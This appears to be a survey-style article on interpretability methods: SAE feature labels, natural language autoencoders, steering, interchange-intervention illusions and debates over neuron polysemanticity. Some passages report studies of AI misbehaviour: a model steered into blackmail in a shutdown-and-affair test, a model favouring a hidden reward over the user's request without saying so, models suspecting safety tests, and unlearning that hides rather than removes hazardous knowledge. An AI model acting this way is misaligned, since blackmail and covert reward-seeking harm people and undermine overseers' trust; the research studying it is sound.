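Three experts each spent about two hours with the tool. They assigned final categories to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on each expert's decisions sorted the rest.

| | Well explained | Fault of the feature | Fault of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 8,403 (51%) | 7,180 (44%) | 801 (5%) |
| Expert 2 | 7,567 (46%) | 7,387 (45%) | 1,430 (9%) |
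| Expert 3 | 7,319 (45%) | 7,655 (47%) | 1,410 (9%) |

Nearly all of the feature's faults were cases of noisy activation. If that is right, better labels would fix only a small part of the problem, and training better SAEs would help more. It would also mean that replacing neurons with SAE features has not solved the problem of choosing the right unit.

The exact counts are unreliable because most of them come from the classifiers. The team compared the categories with a reference set of 233 features that one researcher had judged with help from a language model. The experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 for agreement with this set, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the classifiers' decisions scored 0.23 to 0.29. Among the features that experts judged by hand, noise was also more common than label faults, by 16 to 5, 20 to 9 and 25 to 6. But these features aren't a random sample, because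 the tool had selected many of them for being typical or hard to classify.

The experts also labelled features "noisy" based on the examples that made them fire, without intervening to see what the features did. A feature that prepares the model to write about applications could fire in many different contexts and look noisy, even though its effect is consistent. The team acknowledges that features defined by their outputs, and polysemantic ones, may need their own categories. Some features that appear faulty could therefore have consistent effects on the output that the experts did not examine.

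Human experts caught many noisy features that the scores missed. A rule based only on scores recognised 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and passed 58% of them as well explained, whereas the experts' results, including the classifiers' decisions, recognised 67% to 87%. One expert also found that one feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but a different feature fired on "state". Each label looked accurate by itself, and the gap appeared only when the expert compared the two sets of examples.

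### Describing activations without examples

A natural language autoencoder describes what is happening inside a model at one moment, so it doesn't need a list of examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer *V*, receives the whole list of activations *h* from one layer at one token and writes a description of a few paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor *R*, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training makes this error as small as possible on average:

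‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

The trained systems reproduce about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Each description applies to one token in one text, so it can't mislead anyone about how a unit behaves on other inputs. It can still be wrong, because the training rewards a good reconstruction whether or not the description is true, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code that looks like English.

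To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers reworded them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also tried five settings in which they could predict what the activations should contain. The descriptions became more informative during training, but sometimes only a little, as on one classification task where accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

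The descriptions still contain many false claims, and training did not make these noticeably rarer. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens rather than appearing once. These checks cover claims about the text, which anyone can read. They don't measure how often the verbalizer is wrong about the model's plans or beliefs, and the verbalizer might infer things that the activations don't contain.

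Interventions provide some evidence about plans. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gave them a direction for steering:

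Δ = *R*(edited description) − *R*(original description)

When they added enough of Δ to the model's activations at that point, it stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The steering might also have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing a plan, since that word was in the edited description.

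A second experiment reduces this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, then steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. The edit changed the described reward, not which number to choose, so this is better evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

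Some descriptions include the claim that the model suspects a safety test, even when the model writes nothing about one. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it. When they made test prompts more realistic, mentions of a test in the descriptions stayed level or fell. When they steered the model towards or away from representing a test, the mentions rose or fell accordingly. Their frequency is therefore useful for comparing conditions, but not for measuring how strongly the model suspects a test. In one scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the model wrote openly about being tested more often than the sampled descriptions mentioned it.

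## Features with the same examples and different effects

Two features can have nearly the same examples, and so get the same label, even though only one of them affects the model's answer to a given prompt. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe such a pair in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of early findings from Anthropic. They asked a model for the colour of grass in one word, and it answered "Green". Two of the features active on this prompt, A and B, usually fire on the word "green" and in contexts about the colour. Both were active at the same token and came from similar middle layers. Their top-activating examples looked alike (computer code involving the colour), and nearly all the output tokens they promoted most were related to green.

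On this evidence, both features should have contributed to the answer. But inhibiting B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting A left it unchanged.

Feature A affected the answer to a different question, which asked for the hex value of green. Programs and web pages often write colours as six-digit hex codes, with two digits each for red, green and blue, so 00FF00 is pure green and 0000FF is pure blue. When the researchers inhibited A, the model's answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF. The label "green" fits both features but is too broad to predict which questions each one affects.

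The unchanged answer to the grass question doesn't prove that A had no influence there. Inhibiting A may have made "Green" slightly less likely without changing the answer, or other features may have compensated.

### Ranking the features downstream

A feature's effect depends partly on which later features respond to it, so Goel and colleagues propose listing these downstream features alongside the examples.

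Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. According to an earlier paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and contributes to the output of every later MLP layer (the processing blocks that contain the model's neurons). These features also only approximate the model. When the researchers substituted them for the MLP layers, the output matched the original model's in only about half of cases.

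In the simplest case, a feature with direction *d*ᵢ affects a later feature with weights *w*ⱼ in proportion to *d*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ, called a virtual weight. Even a large virtual weight has no effect if the two features are never active together. According to another paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Goel and colleagues used a ranking called TWERA, which adjusts each virtual weight for how the two features are active together on real text.

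The rankings for the two green features were very different. A's downstream features predict the next digits of a hex code and detect code that sets a colour. B's are about naming colours in various languages and in code, and one of them makes the model output "green".

To see whether such lists help more generally, the researchers collected 10 groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a particular prompt when they multiplied its activation by a negative number. They asked the language model Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. It ranked each group several times, with the correct feature in every position twice. If the correct feature came *r*th out of *n*, its normalised rank was

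(*r* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted output tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random guessing among four candidates would put the correct feature at position 2.5 on average. Opus averaged about 2.4 with the examples alone and about 2.1 with all three kinds of information, so it was still often wrong. The sample was also small, with only ten groups. If Opus ranked each group the same way every time, an average over ten random rankings would typically differ from the chance score of 0.5 by about 0.12, so even the score of 0.355 could be partly due to luck.

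The researchers picked these groups because their members look alike, so the results don't measure how common the problem is. The choice also favours the new method, because the features in a group had similar examples and output tokens but weren't matched on their downstream features, so the downstream features could help more.

The model output "blue" when asked for the colour of a sapphire, and three features seemed like possible causes. The researchers interpreted the first as a general colour feature. The second promoted the word "blue" and its examples seemed to be about blue, but its downstream features concerned RGB codes, which suggested that it represented red, green and blue as a set. The third was consistently about naming the colour blue, and it was the only one that changed the answer (to "red") when the researchers inhibited it.

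Goel and colleagues also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that someone plans to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. They found several features related to "desperation" with similar examples and output tokens. When they steered the model towards one of these features, it committed blackmail, but none of the others had this effect. The downstream features of the feature that caused blackmail suggested acting on desperation, whereas those of the others suggested discussing it.

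Someone who wanted to monitor the model for desperate behaviour could easily have chosen the wrong feature from the examples. But this is one scenario, and Goel and colleagues don't report whether they interpreted the downstream features before they knew the steering results. They ask readers to treat the whole study as preliminary.

### Features that track inputs and features that drive outputs

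Some features have very clear examples but almost no useful effect on what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes.

To tell them apart, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most, using the same calculation as the VocabProj labels. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they steer the model strongly with the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and find the token from the list that the model now ranks highest. If this token has probability *p* and rank *r* among the *V* tokens in the model's vocabulary, the score is approximately

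(1 − *r*/*V*) *p*

The team scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Few features scored high on both measures. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both.

An early feature that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it moderately after "She saw a" produced a sentence about a teacher, and steering strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A later feature that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. A list of the feature's most activating tokens would not have included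 "hair", though someone who read the surrounding text might have noticed that "hair" tended to come next.

Choosing features by output score made steering work better. The team counted how often the 20 promoted tokens appeared in each steered text of up to 20 tokens. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 with all features to 1.1–1.4 with only those with very high output scores. Removing features at random made no significant difference. Some of the gain comes from the method itself, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

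AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, is a more independent check because a language model judges whether the text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. SAE steering had scored 0.191 and 0.140 on it in two layers of Gemma 2 9B. Arad and colleagues reached 0.546 and 0.470 with a filter on output scores, which they describe as a two- to threefold improvement. But their own run without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter raised the scores by about 86% and 21%. Asking the model to include the concept scored about 1.07 in both cases.

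The output score might not distinguish the two green features, because it comes from a single neutral prompt and feature A's effect appeared only when the researchers asked for a hex code.

### Turning effects into descriptions and pictures

In vision, researchers have used interventions to write the labels themselves. Many language models that accept images have a separate vision encoder, which turns a picture into activations for the language model to read. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, give the encoder a plain white image and add a feature's direction to its activations at every position:

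*h* ← *h* + α*d*

Here *h* is the list of activations at one position, *d* is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. The researchers then ask the language model what it sees and use the answer as the feature's label, so they don't need to collect photographs.

For one feature, the label based on the top five images described a bird perched on a branch amid blossoms, while the label from steering described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries. The bird probably just happened to appear in many of the photographs.

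To see how often this happens, the team examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well their labels matched the active regions of images. When the labelling model was given whole photographs with the active regions highlighted, it gave animal labels to 125 features that steering had identified as background. When the rest of each photograph was hidden, the number fell to 23 for Gemma 3's encoder and 19 for the encoder of a second model, InternVL3. If the steering labels were right, hiding the irrelevant parts fixed most of these errors without an intervention. The features were selected for disagreement, so the counts don't give the error rate for features in general.

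Steering alone usually produced worse labels than photographs did. In one test, an image generator drew pictures from each label, and the team measured how often such a picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For Gemma 3, this happened 67.5% of the time with steering labels and 79.1% with labels from highlighted photographs. A third method, which showed the model the photographs while steering with the feature, reached 83.8%. Random directions produced much worse labels than real features, so steering labels contain information about the features. Steering labels may be most useful as a check on labels from photographs, which tended to be better when the steering label had a similar meaning.

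Words can be too coarse for features that differ only in visual detail. In an example from Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, two features fire on nearly the same images and in the same regions, but one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. The team makes such differences visible by changing a feature's activation and turning the result back into a picture. For a feature with activation *z* and direction *d*, they replace the activations *h* with

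*h* + (γ − 1) *z* *d*

so γ = 1 changes nothing, γ = 2 doubles the feature and γ = 0 removes it. A second network then converts the altered activations into an image. For one bird feature, the top photographs showed pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have been about the tail's pose or about birds in flight. When the researchers increased the feature, the tail in the picture turned whiter.

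They tested how much these pictures help with 1,000 features and five pairs of similar photographs for each. The language model GPT-5.6-Terra had to choose which photograph in a pair activated the feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the percentages it got right for DINOv3, one of two vision encoders in the study:

| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
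|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written label | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and edited pictures | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top images and weakly activating images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Across both encoders, adding the edited pictures to the top and weakly activating images improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, but never by more than 1.8 points. Adding weakly activating images to the top ones helped more in every case, by up to 6.9 points. Researchers with limited time should probably start with the weakly activating images, since they need no intervention.

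The edited pictures also aren't always faithful. When Gu and colleagues tested their edits, the feature moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. As with feature visualization, some of what appears in the picture may come from the network that generates it.

### When an intervention creates its own route

The result of an intervention depends on the prompt, as feature A showed, and on the strength. The "hair" feature produced sensible text at one strength and endless repetition at a higher one. A researcher who finds no effect may have tried the wrong prompt or strength. It's also possible to credit a feature with the wrong role, because an intervention can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

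Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with interchange interventions along a single direction. For a direction *v* of length 1, the activations *h* become

*h* + (*v* · *h*′ − *v* · *h*) *v*

where *h*′ holds the activations from the other input. Their simplest example is a network with three neurons that copies its input *x* to its output. The neurons take the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first neuron is disconnected, because its value never reaches the output. The second is dormant, which means that it could affect the output but never varies. The third does all the work.

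Now suppose the input is 1 and a researcher swaps in values from an input of 5.

| Direction swapped | Values of the three neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third neuron | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First and second neurons in equal parts | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last swap gives the right output without changing the neuron that normally carries the information. The direction combines the disconnected neuron, which differs between the two inputs, with the dormant neuron, so the swap turns this difference into activity in the dormant neuron. Swapping either of these two neurons alone would have no effect.

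To look for this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone, the model correctly names Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had identified the parts of the model that track which name comes first, and the MLP in layer 8 did not seem to be an important one. The team used distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction until swapping values along it produces the desired answers. They used it to look for a direction for name order in that MLP and another in the residual stream, through which the information has to pass.

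The difference between the right name's score and the wrong name's score measures how strongly the model prefers the right one. It averages about 3.5, which means odds of roughly 33 to 1. A reduction of more than 100% in this difference means that the model comes to prefer the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
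| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

When the researchers removed the part of each direction that cannot influence the output, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, as the toy example would suggest, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. They also gave the MLP random weights and found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one, so the search can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing about names.

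### The reply and a later test

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions are probably common but reject the word "illusion". In their view, these directions reflect how a network actually spreads information over many neurons, and a real representation can easily include a part that later layers don't use.

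Wu and colleagues support this with the toy network's third neuron, which Makelov and colleagues consider the genuine route. Part of the neuron's direction cancels out on the way to the output. Wu and colleagues calculate that without that part, swapping from 5 into 1 raises the output only to 1.8, or 20% of the full change, so the test would wrongly reject this neuron.

The formula for a swap requires a direction of length 1, and this calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than that. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it would make the loss larger, but in this network rescaling restores the output to 5, so the genuine neuron passes. The misleading direction also passes, because only one combination of the three neurons affects the output and the test reduces both directions to that combination. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is good. In GPT-2, the test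 can give different results for different directions because the MLP writes 768 numbers to the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger argument about the GPT-2 evidence. The swap in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a reduction in preference can look large when behaviour hardly changes. For instance, if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference would fall by about 50%. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 usually starts from odds of 33 to 1, and cutting that preference by 46.7% would leave roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that GPT-2 spreads the task over several components, and that three with such an effect would reliably change the answer.

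The two groups also disagree about an experiment with facts, in which a direction in an MLP made the larger GPT-2 XL output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only switch the model to the other answer in the pair. Makelov, Lange and colleagues concede part of this in their 2024 conference version, where they describe the effect as strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and Wu and colleagues' reply. Both groups found a useful direction for name order in the residual stream, so they disagree mainly about what the MLP results mean.

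Later work has studied how often interventions produce misleading successes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, which can be harmless or can activate hidden pathways. To study the harmful cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but an intervention could activate them. The researchers could also switch them off to see whether an intervention's success depended on them.

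Searches for an effective direction often used the planted pathways. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the planted pathway caused unusual activity in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of successful swaps got more than half of their effect from it. Measuring how far the swap had moved the activations from natural ones did little to detect these cases. A better test was to force later neurons back into their range on ordinary prompts with the same answer and measure how much of the effect disappeared.

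Liu and Chen then applied this check to the original models, which had no planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on unusual activity in later neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of search on a grammar task, but they had prevented that search from using the genuine direction. These results suggest the problem is rare in ordinary use of the smaller models. They don't rule it out, because the check often misses pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

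The green features are less prone to this problem than the directions in GPT-2's MLP, because nobody optimised the features to change the model's answer. But an SAE-like feature's activation is never negative on real text, so inhibiting it with a negative multiplier is also an unnatural intervention. It would be useful to set feature B to zero and check whether the model still outputs that grass is green.

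## Neurons that look incoherent from their examples

The two "green" features had similar examples but different effects. A neuron can also have examples that look unrelated even though it plays one consistent role in the network. Someone who misses that role may call the neuron polysemantic or decide it means nothing. In late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, argued that people in the field had made this mistake with a great many neurons.

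### Cats, cars and a V shape

The best-known polysemantic neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of Inception-V1, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers have often cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped establish that view but now argues, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), that it was wrong.

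According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, Cammarata went back to the neuron's top images and its connections to earlier and later neurons and concluded that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also excite it, while soft, rounded shapes usually suppress it.

This explanation has the advantage of covering images that "cats and cars" does not. But people find patterns easily, as the BERT annotators showed, and any two objects have some shape in common. A stricter test would use V shapes on their own, along with cats and cars whose V shapes an artist had rounded off. If the new label is right, only the isolated V shapes should activate the neuron.

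Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit (a set of connected neurons) that originally illustrated superposition. A car detector in one layer seemed to spread into several dog detectors in the next. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing information about cars in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. That would be useful only if a later neuron used the combination, but Cammarata now reports that none does.

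Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception-V1 looked interpretable. Cammarata blames this on the network's design and on weak tools, including feature visualization, which sometimes added misleading textures. Cammarata also trained a network of similar size on the same data, using a more modern design called ConvNeXt. In its last layer, 99% to 100% of neurons were easy to interpret.

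The comparison is good evidence that a network of this size doesn't have to mix unrelated concepts. But if a better design produces clearer neurons, the old neurons really were messier, and better tools alone would not have made them clear. Cammarata makes a more modest claim about the old neurons, having retrained the original design, followed its least legible neurons, and found that they were spreading into related concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

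Cammarata cut one layer of Inception-V1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings, replaced neurons for curves at particular angles. This is also evidence against the idea that networks combine unrelated things when they are short of neurons, since ten neurons should have been few enough for that to happen.

### How a neuron spreads to unlike examples

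Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalization. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but a list of examples could easily include "iy" and "do it yourself" without "diy", and the neuron would then look polysemantic.

The way a tool displays examples can also hide a connection between them. Cammarata describes a neuron that fires on text about the *Titanic* and also seemed to have some unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the team's tool missed this because it considered only the text that came before.

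Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, the team estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata contrasts this with a 2023 project that Cammarata started, in which Bills and colleagues could interpret 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and criteria, so comparing them doesn't show how much clearer neurons have become.

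The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. The *Titanic* neuron fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, and a strict reader might count those as separate jobs. Cammarata warns against treating the number as precise and presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

Some researchers were unconvinced, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public too optimistic a view of the field, which Hilton estimates has explained less than 0.01% of how the top models work.

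### The sign of an activation

Anthropic's study starts from what a neuron adds to the model's output, and in many recent language models this depends on the activation's sign. These models use gated neurons, which multiply two sums together:

*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

Here *x* is the list of activations that enters the processing block, and *g* and *u* are two sets of learned weights. SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to near zero, so the first sum acts as a gate. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector *w* to the residual stream.

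| Gate, *g* · *x* | Second sum, *u* · *x* | Activation *a* | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (open) | 2 | 5.7 | a lot of *w* |
| 3 (open) | −2 | −5.7 | a lot of −*w* |
| −3 (nearly closed) | −2 | 0.3 | a little of *w* |

A ReLU neuron can only add *w*, but a gated neuron can also add −*w*, which promotes the tokens that *w* suppresses. If a researcher sorts examples from the highest activation down, the strong negative activations come last, so a list of the top examples omits them.

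Shone and Dunlap found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The gate is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron does this by adding −*w*. An existing machine-written description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

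Even a list of the neuron's most negative activations might puzzle a reader, because computer security and the Bible have little in common. The connection is the word the neuron helps the model produce.

### Two unrelated concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find out what a neuron's vector contributes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the lens as a way to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number would change if each input number changed slightly. The lens averages such tables over many positions in text.

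On this evidence, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. That is far fewer than the variety of the neurons' inputs would suggest, and it fits Cammarata's account. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. In another test, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

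The words "at once" narrow the 1% claim. A neuron adds either *w* or −*w*, so it could promote one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, without promoting both together. The figure also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some positions contribute very noisy values to the average, and their improved version of the lens filters out spurious tokens. A lens that translates vectors into words might miss a contribution that no word expresses, such as help with counting.

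A description based on output can also hide real differences between inputs. "Adds *John*" is a good label for what neuron 2760 does to the next word, but the cracking tool and the Gospel author share little except a name. Someone who used the neuron to detect discussions of password cracking would get false positives from text about the Bible. The label also doesn't specify when the neuron fires, and there may be many sentences in which "John" comes next but other neurons promote it.

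### Choosing neurons for detection and steering

A neuron's inputs matter most for detecting something in a text, and its outputs matter most for steering. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore used both in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They had either an AI agent or a simple similarity search select neurons in openly available models, based on the neurons' top-activating passages, machine-written descriptions and J-lens readings of what they add.

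The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods, even though the neurons needed no extra training. But the researchers combined three kinds of evidence to choose the neurons, so the results don't show how much the outputs added to what the examples already revealed.

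The researchers also compared the neurons of finetuned models with those of the original models. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that finetuning had introduced. It also helped show that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge instead of removing it.

### Grouping firings by what drives and uses them

The companion study to Cammarata's essay, by Tigges and colleagues, also looks at a neuron's inputs and outputs. It traces which earlier neurons drove individual firings and which later neurons used the output, then groups firings with similar connections into "modes". Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the model processes them in the same way.

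The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons called experts. Most neurons had either a single mode or several modes, one of which had nearly all the effect. For instance, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

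They also tested how much weak activations matter. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This gives researchers some reason to focus on strong activations, as long as they look at both positive and negative ones. But if a neuron processes a million tokens, each of these extremes contains 30,000 activations, so the top twenty are a tiny sample of those that matter.

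AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions in place of the real values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
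- A model wrote new text from the description, and some of it excited the neurons more than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% accuracy makes the judge seem more precise than it is, because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is 95% accurate both on those passages and on the rest. It would pick 95 of the 100, but also 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 16% of its picks would be right.

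DeepTech describes a harder test from Cammarata's essay, with 200 randomly chosen neurons. An AI agent wrote texts that should excite each neuron according to its description, and others that were similar in meaning but should not. Where the team could evaluate the description, 76% of the texts meant to excite the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar texts. The descriptions helped distinguish even closely related texts, though about a quarter of the texts expected to strongly excite the neuron did not.

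Tigges and colleagues also ran baselines with random directions, which are necessary because of the BERT result. The 95% figure cannot replace these baselines because it compares two kinds of text for the same neuron.

### Fewer neurons, or better sorting?

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, tested whether the sparsity result holds in 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear role, someone tracing a single prediction in the largest Gemma 3 model would have to examine a very large number of them.

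The 92.2% figure also excludes a shared expert that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. When inneratom-ai included it, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all these neurons together did better, needing only 12%.

The same reply also reports that the neurons inside experts looked unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router had sent to them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The reply does not include this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

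### Small circuits made of neurons

If neurons were arbitrary mixtures, a model would presumably need a great many of them for even a simple task. Arora and colleagues tested how many Llama 3.1 8B needs to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They scored each neuron's influence on 300 pairs of such sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones and set all others to their average values. On 40 new pairs, they measured

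faithfulness = (*m*ᶜ − *m*⁰) / (*m* − *m*⁰)

where *m* is how strongly the full model prefers the right verb form, *m*ᶜ is the same preference with only the chosen neurons working normally, and *m*⁰ is the preference with none of them doing so. A score of 1 means that the chosen neurons reproduce the model's full preference.

About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score across four versions of the task. When the researchers disabled only those neurons, the preference almost disappeared. SAE features did no better on either test. With an older method of scoring influence, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits, so part of the earlier case against neurons came from the scoring method.

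In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer. This result shows that people can recognise and use the roles of some groups of neurons, although a small circuit can still contain neurons that nobody can describe.

### Neurons that still look mixed

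*DUNE* (2026) also treats neurons as mixtures, and presents three from a Gemma model. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The method divides each neuron into about twenty subunits, and those the researchers examined showed more specific patterns, such as sports scores or cell biology. The third neuron had a label score of 0.93 before the split, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a neuron responds to only one kind of text.

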